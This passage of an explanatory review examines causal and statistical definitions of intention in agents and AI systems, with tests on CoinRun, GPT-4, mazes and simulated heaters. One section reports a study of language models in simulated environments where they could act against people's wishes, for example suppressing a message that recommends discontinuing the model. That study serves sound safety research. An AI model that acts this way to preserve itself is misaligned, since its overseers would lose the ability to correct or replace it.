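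Ward and colleagues therefore follow Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner in allowing sets of outcomes. Any two of Alice's benefits form a smallest set, so each benefit belongs to one, and she intends them all. Donating also signs her up for the charity's newsletter, which she doesn't care about. The newsletter doesn't belong to any smallest set, because removing it from a set never changes whether she would donate.

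#### Outcomes in particular settings

An agent may also intend different outcomes in different settings. Suppose a spy sends false signals to enemy submarines to lead them into a minefield. The spy intends them to go east when the minefield is to the east and west when it is to the west. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive, but a submarine picks its direction at random and enters the minefield anyway. The spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it.

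To handle such cases, Ward and colleagues use a contextual intervention, which fixes a variable in some settings and leaves its usual equation in place in all others. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative policy from the reference set, and U the agent's utility. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if there is a set of variables Y, including the outcome, and a set of settings W, including the given one, such that

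E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed in W to the values π would give it]

and no smaller Y or W would do. E stands for expected utility, and W may differ from one variable in Y to another. Requiring the smallest Y excludes side effects such as the newsletter. Requiring the smallest W excludes luck, such as the submarine that enters the minefield without a signal.

### The recommender in numbers

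In the basic version of the recommender example, half of all users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the algorithm knows which. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content. A user watches if the content is addictive or matches their preference, which earns the algorithm 1. Otherwise it earns 0. The last column shows what each policy would earn if users who prefer drama were going to watch whatever the algorithm showed them:

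| Policy | Expected utility | Expected utility with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 |
| Match the user's preference | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always drama | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose the algorithm shows everyone addictive content, and we compare this with always showing comedy. Always showing comedy earns 0.5, because only users who prefer comedy watch. If users who prefer drama were guaranteed to watch too, it would earn 1, which is as good as showing addictive content. So the algorithm intentionally causes users who prefer drama to watch.

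In this comparison, the algorithm doesn't intentionally cause users who prefer comedy to watch, because they would have watched anyway. When the addictive policy is compared with "always drama" instead, the algorithm intentionally causes those users to watch, but not the users who prefer drama. If the reference set includes both alternatives, the algorithm intends both groups to watch.

Users who fall asleep with the app running no longer cause a problem, because the algorithm earns the same from them under every policy. Guaranteeing the outcome for them would not change its action, so the smallest W excludes them. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that would be the same under all its policies.

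But the table also shows a limit of the example. Matching each user's preference already earns 1, the same as showing addictive content. Compared with this alternative, the inequality holds before we guarantee anything, so the smallest set is empty and the algorithm doesn't intend users to watch. This seems right for this comparison, because the aim of getting people to watch explains why the algorithm doesn't show everyone comedy, but not why it shows addictive content instead of what people like.

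Ward and colleagues also derive a simple check from the causal graph. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to the outcome and from there to its utility. If a person gets no utility from light, directly or indirectly, they cannot have lit the fire for light. For any graph with such a path, some equations and probabilities would make the agent intend the outcome, but the actual ones may not, so the path alone doesn't establish intention.

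### Where the definition gives odd answers

The definition has a problem when an agent values something both as a means and for its own sake. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, worth 10 to her, which will get her a job, also worth 10. The effort of studying is worth -1, so studying gives her a total of 19. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow, and not studying would give her 20. Good grades alone are therefore a smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would stop her studying. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would give her 10, so she would still study. The definition therefore implies that she doesn't intend to get a job. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same problem because it uses the same kind of minimality condition.

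Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. Her accomplishment and the job then form a smallest set together, because fixing her accomplishment doesn't get her the job. The result depends on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes, as it does in a well-known trolley case. A trolley is about to kill five people, and someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts it intends to hit him but not to kill him. If one variable covers both, they intend to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that one variable is appropriate if the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. But what someone can imagine is a fact about their internal representations, which a structural account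 is supposed to avoid using.

A guarantee can also change an action by making another action possible. Suppose a person in a cold, dark room can tend a fire or read, but not both. Warmth is worth 2 to them and reading 3, but they cannot read in the dark, so they light a fire for the warmth. If someone guaranteed them light, they would read instead. On Ward and colleagues' definition, they therefore intended to produce light as well as warmth, although the light was of no use to them while they tended the fire.

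Asking what they would have done if the fire gave no light gives the right answer here, since they would have lit it anyway. A defender of the definition could therefore also require that removing the outcome, together with other outcomes if necessary, would remove the reason for the action. Light would then not count as intended in the case of the fire, but both deaths still would in Louis's case, because he would not plant a bomb that killed nobody.

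### Inferring intention from behaviour

To apply the subjective definition, an observer has to know the agent's utilities and its subjective causal model. Ward and colleagues think the causal models of real AI systems are difficult to examine, so they also define a behavioural intention that requires neither.

The idea comes from *Discovering agents* (2023), in which Kenton and colleagues treat agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their environment changed in relevant ways. Ward and colleagues represent such a system with a policy oracle, Γ, which they credit to Richens and Everitt. This function takes an intervention on the environment and returns the policy the system would follow under it. For example, a person's oracle might return "light the fire on cold days" for an ordinary room and "never light the fire" for a room with a heater that is always on.

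Let M be the true causal model of the environment and π the policy the system follows in it, so that Γ(M) = π. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a smallest Y, with a smallest W, such that

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed in W to the values π would give it)

On this definition, a system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change the system's policy. The observer no longer has to compare expected utilities and can look for a change of policy instead. They also don't have to choose a reference set, because the system's response shows which alternative it prefers.

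However, an observer never sees a whole policy oracle, only how the system responds to one intervention in each experiment. Confirming that a set is the smallest may therefore take many experiments. If guaranteeing ten outcomes together changes the policy, there are 1,022 smaller non-empty sets that might have been enough, even before we consider different settings. The definition also counts any change of policy, so it may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of adaptive systems, as Ward and colleagues accept.

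### When the two definitions agree

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent behaviourally intends exactly what it subjectively intends if it meets two conditions:

- **Robust optimality:** under every intervention, the agent follows a policy with the highest possible expected utility.
- **Tie-breaking:** the agent follows π instead of an alternative π̂ only if π earns strictly more.

The proof relies on the guarantee making no difference to an agent that keeps following π. The guarantee fixes Y to the values π would have given it anyway, so π performs equally well with or without it.

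Suppose the agent changes from π to π̂ after the guarantee. Robust optimality then requires π̂ to earn at least as much as π. Since the guarantee doesn't change what π earns, π̂ earns at least as much as π did before the guarantee, which is the inequality in the subjective definition. So behavioural intention implies subjective intention.

Suppose the inequality holds, so that π̂ with the guarantee earns at least as much as π. If π̂ earns more, π is no longer optimal, so a robustly optimal agent has to abandon it. If they earn the same, a robustly optimal agent could keep π, but the tie-breaking condition makes it switch. So subjective intention implies behavioural intention. The argument applies to every Y and W, so the smallest sets are also the same under both definitions, as long as the reference set includes the policies the agent might switch to.

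Robust optimality ensures that the agent changes its policy only when it loses nothing by doing so, and always changes when it can gain. Without it, a change might be a mistake or a reflex, and a failure to change might be inertia. The tie-breaking condition matters only when two policies are equally good, as in the recommender example. With the guarantee, showing addictive content and always showing comedy both earn 1. An algorithm that kept showing addictive content would still be optimal, and an observer would wrongly conclude from this that it didn't intend anyone to watch.

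Such ties often disappear when an action has a small downside. Lighting a fire uses up wood, so in a warm room it is strictly better not to light one. But if the recommender's alternatives include matching the user's preference, it can't meet the tie-breaking condition, because matching ties with showing addictive content from the start.

The theorem also uses one causal model for both the environment and the agent's beliefs about it, so it doesn't cover mistakes, such as a man running over a pedestrian without knowing that the pedestrian is his uncle.

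Robust optimality may reintroduce internal representations. Ward and colleagues cite a result by Richens and Everitt that one can infer the correct causal model of an environment from the behaviour of a robust policy oracle. If so, the theorem that justifies the behavioural definition covers only agents whose behaviour encodes a world model, even though the definition doesn't mention one.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that an agent might not need a world model to have intentions. A model-free reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards which actions to favor, without learning to predict their consequences. The paper suggests testing such an agent's aims by disappointment, which could mean a drop in the reward the agent expects when an outcome fails to occur. This still requires access to the agent's internal estimate of future reward.

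The behavioural definition also doesn't specify how long an observer should wait for the action to change, which matters for model-free agents. An agent that has learned to light fires may keep lighting them in a heated room until it learns that this no longer helps. It might stop within a month, but an observer who watched for only a day would see no change of policy.

### Early tests on CoinRun and GPT-4

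Ward and colleagues illustrate the behavioural definition with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. Other researchers had trained one agent on normal levels and another on levels with coins in various places. When they put a coin directly in front of each agent, the first still headed for the end of the level, but the second no longer did. Ward and colleagues conclude that only the second agent intended to get the coin.

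They acknowledge that they couldn't check every smallest set. The experiment shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to go to the end. Putting a coin in front of an agent also doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it, since the agent still has to collect it. The ant experiment has a similar problem, because it uses barriers to stand in for information.

Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by adding information to its prompts. In one example, a user says they may be having a heart attack and asks whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

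In another example, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 hinted at monkeys first and moved on to bananas once the user had said "monkey". This fits the idea that agents also intend the means to their ends.

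These are demonstrations rather than systematic experiments, since Ward and colleagues present only one exchange for each condition. They count a change of policy whenever the meaning of GPT-4's answer changes, but small changes to a prompt can affect a language model's answers in many ways. One of their own examples, about a translation, leaves them unsure whether the definition gives the right result. The ambulance guarantees that help is coming, but it also changes what good advice would be, so a system that had only learned suitable answers to each situation might respond in the same way.

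*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a general form of this problem. Telling a language model that something is true may change its beliefs or lead it to play a role where that thing is true, and it is hard to tell which has happened. A model may therefore not believe a prompt that states "this outcome is guaranteed." *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) urges similar caution about words such as "know" and "pretend" in studies of AI scheming. It compares the claim that models know when they are being tested to the claim that an image classifier knows whether its own computer is indoors because it can tell indoor pictures from outdoor ones.

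### Interventions on newer models

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test at the UK AI Security Institute. They studied 23 language models, the newest of which included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 11 simulated environments where the models could act against people's wishes. In one environment, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the model. The researchers varied 12 features of the environments independently and collected 628,653 samples.

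One of these features was whether the unsanctioned action would achieve its intended outcome. This is close to Gietelink Oldenziel's question about failure. If a model suppresses the message to avoid being discontinued, it should do so less often when suppressing it would not help. But changing this feature had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "some evidence against models being strongly consequence-driven" in their unsanctioned behaviour, and suggest that models respond more to prominent features of the story. Giving a model an explicit goal, or describing a conflict between its goals and people's, had much larger effects.

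This result counts only weakly against explaining the behaviour by an aim. The researchers don't know whether the models understood when an action would be useless. They also described that uselessness more subtly than the threats and conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs. In the Claude 4.5 models, making an action useless affected how often the models said they were being tested about as much as adding threats or conflicts did. An intervention meant to change only an action's consequences may therefore also have changed how the models interpreted the situation.

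Even a large change in behaviour may not reveal the aim an observer suspects. In another environment, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always complied when their goals didn't conflict with the user's, but when the goals conflicted, they often asked the user for clarification instead. The researchers think the models may simply have seen a reason to check.

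Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, used a simpler environment, where changes are easier to interpret. They had GPT-OSS-20B, another OpenAI model, navigate small mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change the model's performance. This suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

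They then blocked the way with a locked door that the model could open only with a key. The model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the key, it picked up the key in only 17% of runs. Removing the door is like guaranteeing that the way is open, so the drop is good evidence that the model usually collected the key to get through the door.

The remaining 17% is harder to explain. In the maze without a door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The same model may therefore sometimes collect a key to open a door and sometimes collect one because it is a key. The behavioural definition has no obvious way to describe this mixture,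 since it only tests whether the policy changed, which it did.

Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough to establish goal-directedness. In addition to studying the model's behaviour, they trained a separate program to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, and it got about 70% of the squares right. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these moves may have been right by chance, but the result suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with an inaccurate map.

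Showing that the model uses this map is harder. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to move the agent or the goal, its choices changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly edits either a model's written reasoning or its internal activity in another grid world to test how each affects the model's actions. These experiments still define a state by what changes when someone intervenes, but they intervene inside the agent, which a structural account does not examine.

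## Comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* defines behavioural intention by comparing what an agent does with what it would do if something else guaranteed an outcome. Compagno and Zennaro instead compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had not acted. If a room is warm on a winter night and would otherwise have been cold, this suggests that someone acted and may have wanted warmth.

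### Actions that depend on their effects

Pearl says that effects "listen to" their causes, meaning that an effect's value depends on the values of its causes. Compagno reverses the metaphor for actions. He argues that an action depends on only some of its effects, whereas an effect depends on all its causes.

To mark this difference, he adds a "want" operator to Pearl's "do". For example, want(Heat = yes) means that heat is an effect the agent intends. He calls a causal model a final model if one variable has the tag "do" and at least one of that variable's effects has the tag "want". The tags don't add any variables, so the final model of the fireplace adds only the hypothesis that people light fires for heat.

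Compagno would test this hypothesis in summer, when rooms are already warm and people should leave their fires unlit. He would also check that people light fires equally often in bright and dark rooms at the same temperature. Without this check, the summer result could also mean that people light fires to see by, because summer rooms are usually bright as well as warm.

In the summer test, heat is certain even without the fire. An experimenter can also prevent the fire from giving heat, which Compagno calls interference. Interference corresponds to Anscombe's objection that Q won't happen even if you do P. The summer test corresponds to another objection she mentions, that Q will happen whether you do P or not.

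Compagno's main example of interference is sport. In his model, sport makes people lose weight, losing weight makes them fit, and being fit makes them live longer. Sport also wins them medals. Suppose the hypothesis is that people do sport to be fit. He proposes a different test for each rival aim:

| Rival aim | Interference | Prediction if fitness is the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Winning medals | Forbid people to enter competitions | They continue |
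| Living longer | Make people smoke | They continue |
| Losing weight | Impose a diet without protein, so that people lose weight but don't become fit | They stop |

Losing weight needs a different kind of test because it is a step on the way to fitness. If the experimenter prevented people from losing weight, they wouldn't become fit either, so they would stop doing sport whichever of the two they wanted. The experimenter therefore prevents fitness but still lets people lose weight. If they stop doing sport, their aim is either fitness or something that follows from it, such as a longer life.

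These tests work only if each interference affects nothing else that people might want. Smoking probably makes people less fit as well as shortening their lives, so someone who gave up sport after being made to smoke could have been aiming for either fitness or a long life. The people also have to know about the interference, because someone who doesn't know that the diet prevents fitness will probably keep training.

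### Why Compagno denies that intention is a cause

*Disjunctivism about Intending* says the predominant view in philosophy is that intending is a mental state. If so, it could be one more cause in the model. Compagno rejects this, partly because of the alleged causal loop.

He also argues that a cause produces all its effects in the same way. If an intention caused someone to light a fire, it would cause both the heat and the light, and nothing in the causal relations would make the heat the aim rather than the light.

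This is true, but a representational theorist can accept it. Davidson identifies the aim by what the person's attitude is about, not by what it causes. Similarly, an order for coal causes both a delivery and a bill, but we can find out which one the customer wanted by reading the order. Compagno's argument shows only that a causal model can't identify the aim if it omits the content of mental states.

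He instead looks for the aim in a relation between two causal systems. He takes this idea from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who held that to act is to make something true that would not otherwise have become true. For example, saying that someone murdered a man implies that the man would otherwise still have been alive.

### Structural final models

Compagno and Zennaro turn this into a formal model. Their main example is a room with three variables: the weather W (0 for bad, 1 for good), the heater H (0 for off, 1 for on) and the temperature T. The weather and the heater both affect the temperature but not each other. They build a structural final model in three steps:

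1. Take the causal model of the room as it would be without the agent.
2. Copy all its variables and equations, and mark the copies with a star. Both versions share the same background variables, so they have the same weather.
3. In the copy, replace the heater's equation with a rule f that depends on the temperature in the original.

If T = W + H in the original, the copy has:

H* = f(T)

T* = W* + H*

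The original describes what would have happened without the agent, and the copy describes what did happen. An observer sees only the starred variables. This reverses the ordinary counterfactual, in which the original contains the observed facts and the copy is hypothetical.

Compagno and Zennaro call the change in the third step an intentional intervention and write it as do*(X* = f(y)). X is the variable the agent sets. Y, the agent's aim, is one of X's effects, and y is the value Y would have had without the agent. An ordinary intervention is the special case in which f always gives the same value and there is no Y.

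The rule f need not be optimal, rational or moral. Compagno and Zennaro want to be able to discover that someone smokes in order to damage their lungs, if the evidence shows this. They contrast this with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's assumption that agents maximise expected utility.

This construction doesn't create a loop. The temperature the room would have had affects the heater, and the heater affects the room's actual temperature. These are different variables, and no arrow leads from the actual temperature back to the temperature the room would have had.

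The two versions can share their background variables only if those variables barely change while the agent acts. If the weather improved before the person reached the heater, the room might already be warm. Compagno and Zennaro therefore assume that agents act much faster than the background changes.

One might object that people often look out of the window before they turn on the heating, so their action depends on the weather too. Compagno and Zennaro reply that the weather only helps them estimate how cold the room will be. Someone who expected to be cold would turn on the heating even if the sun were shining.

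### Detecting an agent

An observer who finds these four records might want to know whether someone has been using the heater:

| Weather | Heater | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | On | Warm |
| Bad | On | Warm |
| Good | Off | Warm |
| Bad | On | Warm |

The room is always warm, and the heater is on exactly when the weather is bad. A structural final model explains this pattern, but the causal model doesn't, because the weather and the heater are independent in it. Suppose the heater stays off unless someone turns it on. Without an agent, the room would be cold in bad weather and warm in good weather. If the agent turns on the heater whenever the room would be cold, then H* = 1 − W and the room is always warm.

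Four records are too few to establish this. If the heater had been on in three randomly chosen records, it would have matched the weather in this way one time in four. A match over hundreds of days would be much harder to explain by chance.

Compagno and Zennaro generalise the example to colliders, which are variables with two or more causes, such as the temperature. Their first identifiability result, a claim about what data can establish, is that if an agent sets one cause of a simple collider in response to the collider, an observer can detect this as a violated independence. In the example, the weather affects the temperature that the room would have had, and the agent sets the heater in response to that temperature. The heater therefore depends on the weather, although the causal model contains no connection between them.

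Compagno and Zennaro suggest that violated independence is a sound but incomplete sign of an agent. It is sound if a violation always means that an agent intervened, and incomplete because an agent can intervene without causing a violation. For example, an agent could hide by setting the heater at random, although this might change how often the heater is on. An agent who set the heater exactly as it would have been anyway would leave no trace. They compare this to lowering your arm at exactly the speed it would have fallen.

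An agent may also avoid detection without trying to. In a version of the example from *Final models*, running the heater also raises the electricity bill. Someone who cares only about a low bill leaves the heater off in all weather, so the heater's state remains independent of the weather.

Even an agent who responds to the temperature may be undetectable. Suppose that, without the agent, the weather and the heater are like two tosses of a fair coin, and the room is cold, warm or hot when T is 0, 1 or 2. The agent turns the heater on if the room would otherwise have been warm, and off if it would have been cold or hot. The room would have been warm in bad weather if the heater would have been on, and in good weather if it would have been off. Each of these happens half the time in that weather, so the agent has the heater on half the time in either weather, and the data look the same as without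 an agent.

Compagno and Zennaro allow irrational rules like this one, so their claim that such interventions "inevitably" violate independence is too strong. They prove that the agent creates a path between the weather and the heater, which makes dependence possible but doesn't guarantee it.

#### Violations without an agent

A violation is a sound sign of an agent only if the causal model is correct. Suppose low air pressure brings bad weather and also trips a faulty switch that turns on the heater. The heater would then be on in bad weather even though nobody had touched it. If the model omits air pressure, an observer would wrongly infer that an agent was at work.

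Compagno and Zennaro exclude such cases by assuming that the background variables are independent, so that none of them is a hidden common cause. They say that a researcher who finds an unexpected dependence can either correct the causal model or, if the model is justified, infer an agent. The researcher can't choose between these from the records alone.

A researcher could learn more by also collecting data from empty houses. If the heater depends on the weather only in occupied houses, a faulty switch is a poor explanation, because it would cause the same dependence in empty houses. Compagno and Zennaro's framework allows for this comparison, since they require the original model to be testable without an agent.

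But a thermostat would also cause a violation, because it follows roughly the rule "turn on the heater if the room would be cold." The heater test seems to show only that some person or device regulates the temperature, so Compagno's concession that his method can't identify actions still applies.

#### The heater simulation

Compagno and Zennaro simulated the example with 10,000 data points. They set the weather and the heater independently, each with a probability of 1/2, and added a tiny amount of noise to the temperature. Using a standard statistical test with a threshold of 0.05, they found no dependence between the weather and the heater. They then added an agent that turns the heater on if T is below 0.5 and off otherwise, and the test showed a dependence.

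However, this agent doesn't keep the room warm. In the simulation without the agent, the heater is on half the time. In a quarter of cases, the weather is bad and the heater would have kept the room warm, but the agent turns it off and the room becomes cold. Reproducing the records above requires assuming that the heater stays off unless someone turns it on.

The simulation checks the method and isn't evidence about people. Its equations imply that the heater will be on in half the cases of bad weather and never in good weather, so a sample of 10,000 was almost certain to show a dependence between the weather and the heater.

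### Discovering which effect the agent wants

Once a researcher assumes that someone is acting intentionally, they still have to find the aim. Compagno and Zennaro use the example of smoking, which has two separate effects, pleasure and tar in the lungs. They call this structure a fork. Their second identifiability result is that a researcher can find the aim in a simple fork by intervening on the effects. If removing pleasure changes how often people smoke and removing lung damage does not, they smoke for pleasure.

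The proof starts from the fact that the agent's rule depends on pleasure and not on damage. Fixing damage at any value therefore doesn't change whether the agent smokes. At least two values of pleasure must lead to different behaviour, since otherwise the rule wouldn't depend on pleasure. The researcher still has to find such values. For example, if the agent smokes only when pleasure is above 1, changing pleasure from 0 to 0.5 has no effect.

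For larger models, Compagno and Zennaro suggest testing every combination of effects, which they admit would take too much computation.

They simulated smoking too. In their equations, smoking adds 0.5 to pleasure, which otherwise averages 1, and 0.3 to damage, which otherwise averages 0. Both also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Without the agent, smoking has a probability of 1/2. The agent smokes if pleasure would otherwise have been above 1. Compagno and Zennaro plot the results for the first three conditions below. The probabilities here follow from their equations, and the last condition is an addition:

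| Condition | Probability of smoking |
|---|---|
| No intervention | About 0.60 |
| Damage fixed at 0 | About 0.60 |
| Pleasure fixed at 0 | 0 |
| Pleasure fixed at 2 | 1 |

The last row is a problem for the account. An agent who smoked to get pleasure would have no reason to smoke if the pleasure were certain anyway. The simulated agent always smokes in this case, so it doesn't smoke to get pleasure, even though its behaviour depends on pleasure.

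The heater simulation has the opposite problem. If something kept the room warm, the agent would leave the heater off, as it should. But if something kept the room cold whatever the heater did, the agent would always turn the heater on, although this would be useless.

Both problems arise because the agent's rule depends only on what would happen without the agent. On a winter night, an unheated room is cold whether its heater works or not, so the rule can't distinguish a useful heater from a useless one. One could fix this by making the rule depend on predictions of both what will happen if the agent acts and what will happen if it doesn't. The agent would then turn on the heater only if the room would be warm with it and cold without it.

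The definition also doesn't require the agent to promote its aim. Someone who heated only rooms that were already warm would still count as having temperature as their aim. Compagno and Zennaro list goal-directedness among their requirements and explain it as making some desired state as probable as possible, but their definition of an intentional intervention doesn't include this condition.

#### Finding aims without experiments

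Compagno and Zennaro leave the discovery of aims from observation alone to future work. *Final models* had already suggested a method, which is to look for combinations of events that never occur. In the heater example with an electricity bill, four combinations are causally possible, and each aim rules out some of them:

| Weather | Heater | Temperature | Bill | Allowed if the aim is exactly warm | Allowed if the aim is never hot | Allowed if the aim is never cold | Allowed if the aim is a low bill |
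|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Off | Cold | Low | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Good | Off | Warm | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad | On | Warm | High | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good | On | Hot | High | No | No | Yes | No |

An observer who sees the heater on in good weather can therefore rule out every aim in the table except never being cold. But if the observer sees only warm rooms, with the heater on in bad weather and off in good weather, the aim may be to keep the room exactly warm, or it may be to never be cold and otherwise save money. Both aims lead to the same behavior, so the observer can't use the missing combinations to tell them apart.

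### What the agent has to know

Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent knows the true causal graph. This assumption brings an internal representation back into an account meant to work without one, although the observer doesn't have to examine that representation.

If one drops the assumption and says only that the action depends on the temperature the room would have had, one has to explain how the agent can respond to that temperature. The room never has it if the agent heats the room in time.

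Sometimes the agent can sense the temperature. A person feels cold and turns on the heater, or a thermostat registers 15 degrees and does the same. An ordinary causal model with two time steps is then enough, because the earlier temperature affects the heater and the heater affects the later temperature. Compagno and Zennaro accept that models with time steps can represent aims without loops, but object that these models require repeated measurements and make it harder to separate the agent's interventions from the system's ordinary workings.

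In other cases, the agent has to predict the temperature. For example, someone may turn on the heating before a frost so that the room never becomes cold. Something in the agent then has to represent the room being cold, which never happens. Compagno and Zennaro seem to have such cases in mind, since they suggest that the agent simulates what would happen and then steers the system towards the outcome it wants.

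This matters more for the constitutive claim than for the evidential one. An observer can use the dependence as evidence of an aim without knowing how the agent makes its predictions. But if intention consists in responding to something that never happens, and an agent can do this only by representing it, then the definition still depends on the agent's internal representations.

### Whether earlier models contain loops

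Compagno and Zennaro present their account partly as a way to avoid loops in earlier models of intention. The earlier model they describe does contain a loop, because the intention depends on the temperature it helps to change. They discuss this model together with models that add variables for decisions and utilities, and cite Ward and colleagues as an example of the latter.

The objection doesn't apply to Ward and colleagues, who require a model's graph to have no loops. They don't add a variable for intention either. For example, the weather could affect a person's decision to turn on the heater, the weather and the heater would affect the temperature, and the temperature would affect the person's utility. No arrow leads back from the temperature or the utility to the decision. They account for the person's interest in later effects by comparing the expected utilities of different policies,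 which doesn't require another arrow. Once someone has chosen a policy, the result is an ordinary causal model.

Compagno and Zennaro also object that models like the one by Ward and colleagues turn the agent into one more mechanism and don't separate the system with an agent from the system without one. This objection is better, because that model has no equation for the decision until someone supplies a policy and doesn't describe what the heater would do if nobody were there. A structural final model does, so it can be used to ask whether anyone has intervened.

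But Ward and colleagues' framework deals more easily with a heater that doesn't work. If running it costs money and doesn't warm the room, an agent that maximises expected utility would leave it off.

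## Measuring intention from the statistics of actions and surroundings

Pandžić and colleagues use five statistical measures to judge how intentional an agent's actions are from a record of those actions and the events around the agent. Compagno and Zennaro's heater test works only if the researcher already has a correct causal model of the room, but this method doesn't need one. They define the measures without reference to beliefs, goals or brains because they want "a universal rather than an anthropomorphic characterization of intention".

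The measured features come from research on human brains, mainly a 2008 model by the neuroscientists Brass and Haggard, which contrasts intentional actions with direct responses to a stimulus. In this model, an intentional action has competing alternatives, persists despite distractions, depends on memory, and responds to complex patterns of events more than to any single event.

In Pandžić and colleagues' set-up, several events happen around the agent at each time step, and the agent then takes one action from a fixed list. For example, the room might be cold and the phone might ring, and the agent might then light a fire. All five measures depend only on the probabilities of these events and actions.

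### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, explain it as the average number of yes/no questions it takes to find out the value of something. One question settles how a fair coin landed, so the coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Something certain has an entropy of 0. If p(a) is the probability of each possible value a, the formula is:

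H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

For a fair die, this gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(A | E), is the uncertainty that remains about A once we know E. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing E reduces the uncertainty:

I(A; E) = H(A) − H(A | E)

Timme and Lapish imagine two coins that each look fair but land the same way up 80% of the time. Seeing the first coin reduces uncertainty about the second from 1 bit to about 0.72 bits, so their mutual information is about 0.28 bits. Mutual information is zero only when two things are independent. It is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which thing affects the other.

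### Conflict

Some neuroscientists regard intentional action as a way of settling a competition between possible responses. *The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action* (Nachev, Wydell and colleagues, 2007) describes a patient with a rare injury to this region, which is active during voluntary movement. The patient had difficulty stopping movements already under way, and this depended on whether responses were competing. The finding comes from only one patient, but it supports a link between conflict and the control of voluntary action.

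Pandžić and colleagues measure conflict as the entropy of the next action given the current events:

Conflict = H(next action | current events)

A reflex has 0 bits of conflict, because the events fully determine the action. Someone who picks one of six actions by rolling a fair die has 2.58 bits.

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne drew this analogy between conflict and entropy in 1957, but he didn't think entropy was enough to measure conflict. *The Curious U* reports that he multiplied entropy by the average strength of the competing responses. With entropy alone, choosing between two biscuits involves as much conflict as choosing between two careers, as long as both options are equally likely in each case.

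Entropy seems to correlate with conflict in some experiments. In *Unraveling the neural basis of repeated moral decisions*, people chose repeatedly whether to give someone a wrong answer, often for a larger reward, and their conflict correlated with the entropy of their responses. But a conflict that always ends the same way produces no entropy, so someone who longs to stay in bed every morning but always gets up has a conflict score of 0.

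It is also unclear whether intention should make actions more or less predictable. Pandžić and colleagues cite Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka, who found a negative correlation between entropy and intention. But *Skilled motor control implies a low entropy of states* (2021) found that people who were better at balancing a pendulum varied their actions more in any given state. Both findings could be right if skilled people vary their movements to keep the result steady. In that case, a steady result seems to be better evidence of an aim than varied movements are, but the conflict measure covers only the movements.

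### Control

Cognitive control is the ability to act on one's goals despite distractions. Pandžić and colleagues borrow an example of a person on the way to work who notices a $20 bill on the ground. If the person walks on, they do so even though the bill made walking on less likely.

They measure this with local mutual information, which concerns one event and one action instead of an average:

i(a; e) = log₂ [p(a | e) / p(a)]

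This is negative when event e makes action a less likely. Suppose the probability of walking on is normally 0.5 and a bill cuts it to 0.125. If the person walks on, then i = log₂ 0.25 = −2, which adds 2 bits to their control score. The total score is the sum of all such negative values, with the sign reversed.

These probabilities describe the agent's own behaviour, which is a problem because perfect self-control then scores 0. A person who never stops for money is just as likely to walk on when there is a bill as when there isn't, so the bill adds nothing to their score. But a person who stops seven times in eight scores 2 bits the one time they walk on.

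The same thing happens in the Stroop test, a standard test of cognitive control in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. *Information Theory and Cognition* reports that this mismatch made Stroop's subjects take 74% longer to respond. Suppose the ink and the word vary independently, and someone always names the ink correctly. The word then has no effect on the probability of any answer, so the control score is 0. The extra time shows that the person had to resist the word, but the measure doesn't include response times.

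One could fix this by using the probabilities for people in general, so that someone who ignores money scores well because most people don't ignore it. But then the observer has to choose a comparison group, which isn't obvious for an ant or a new kind of machine.

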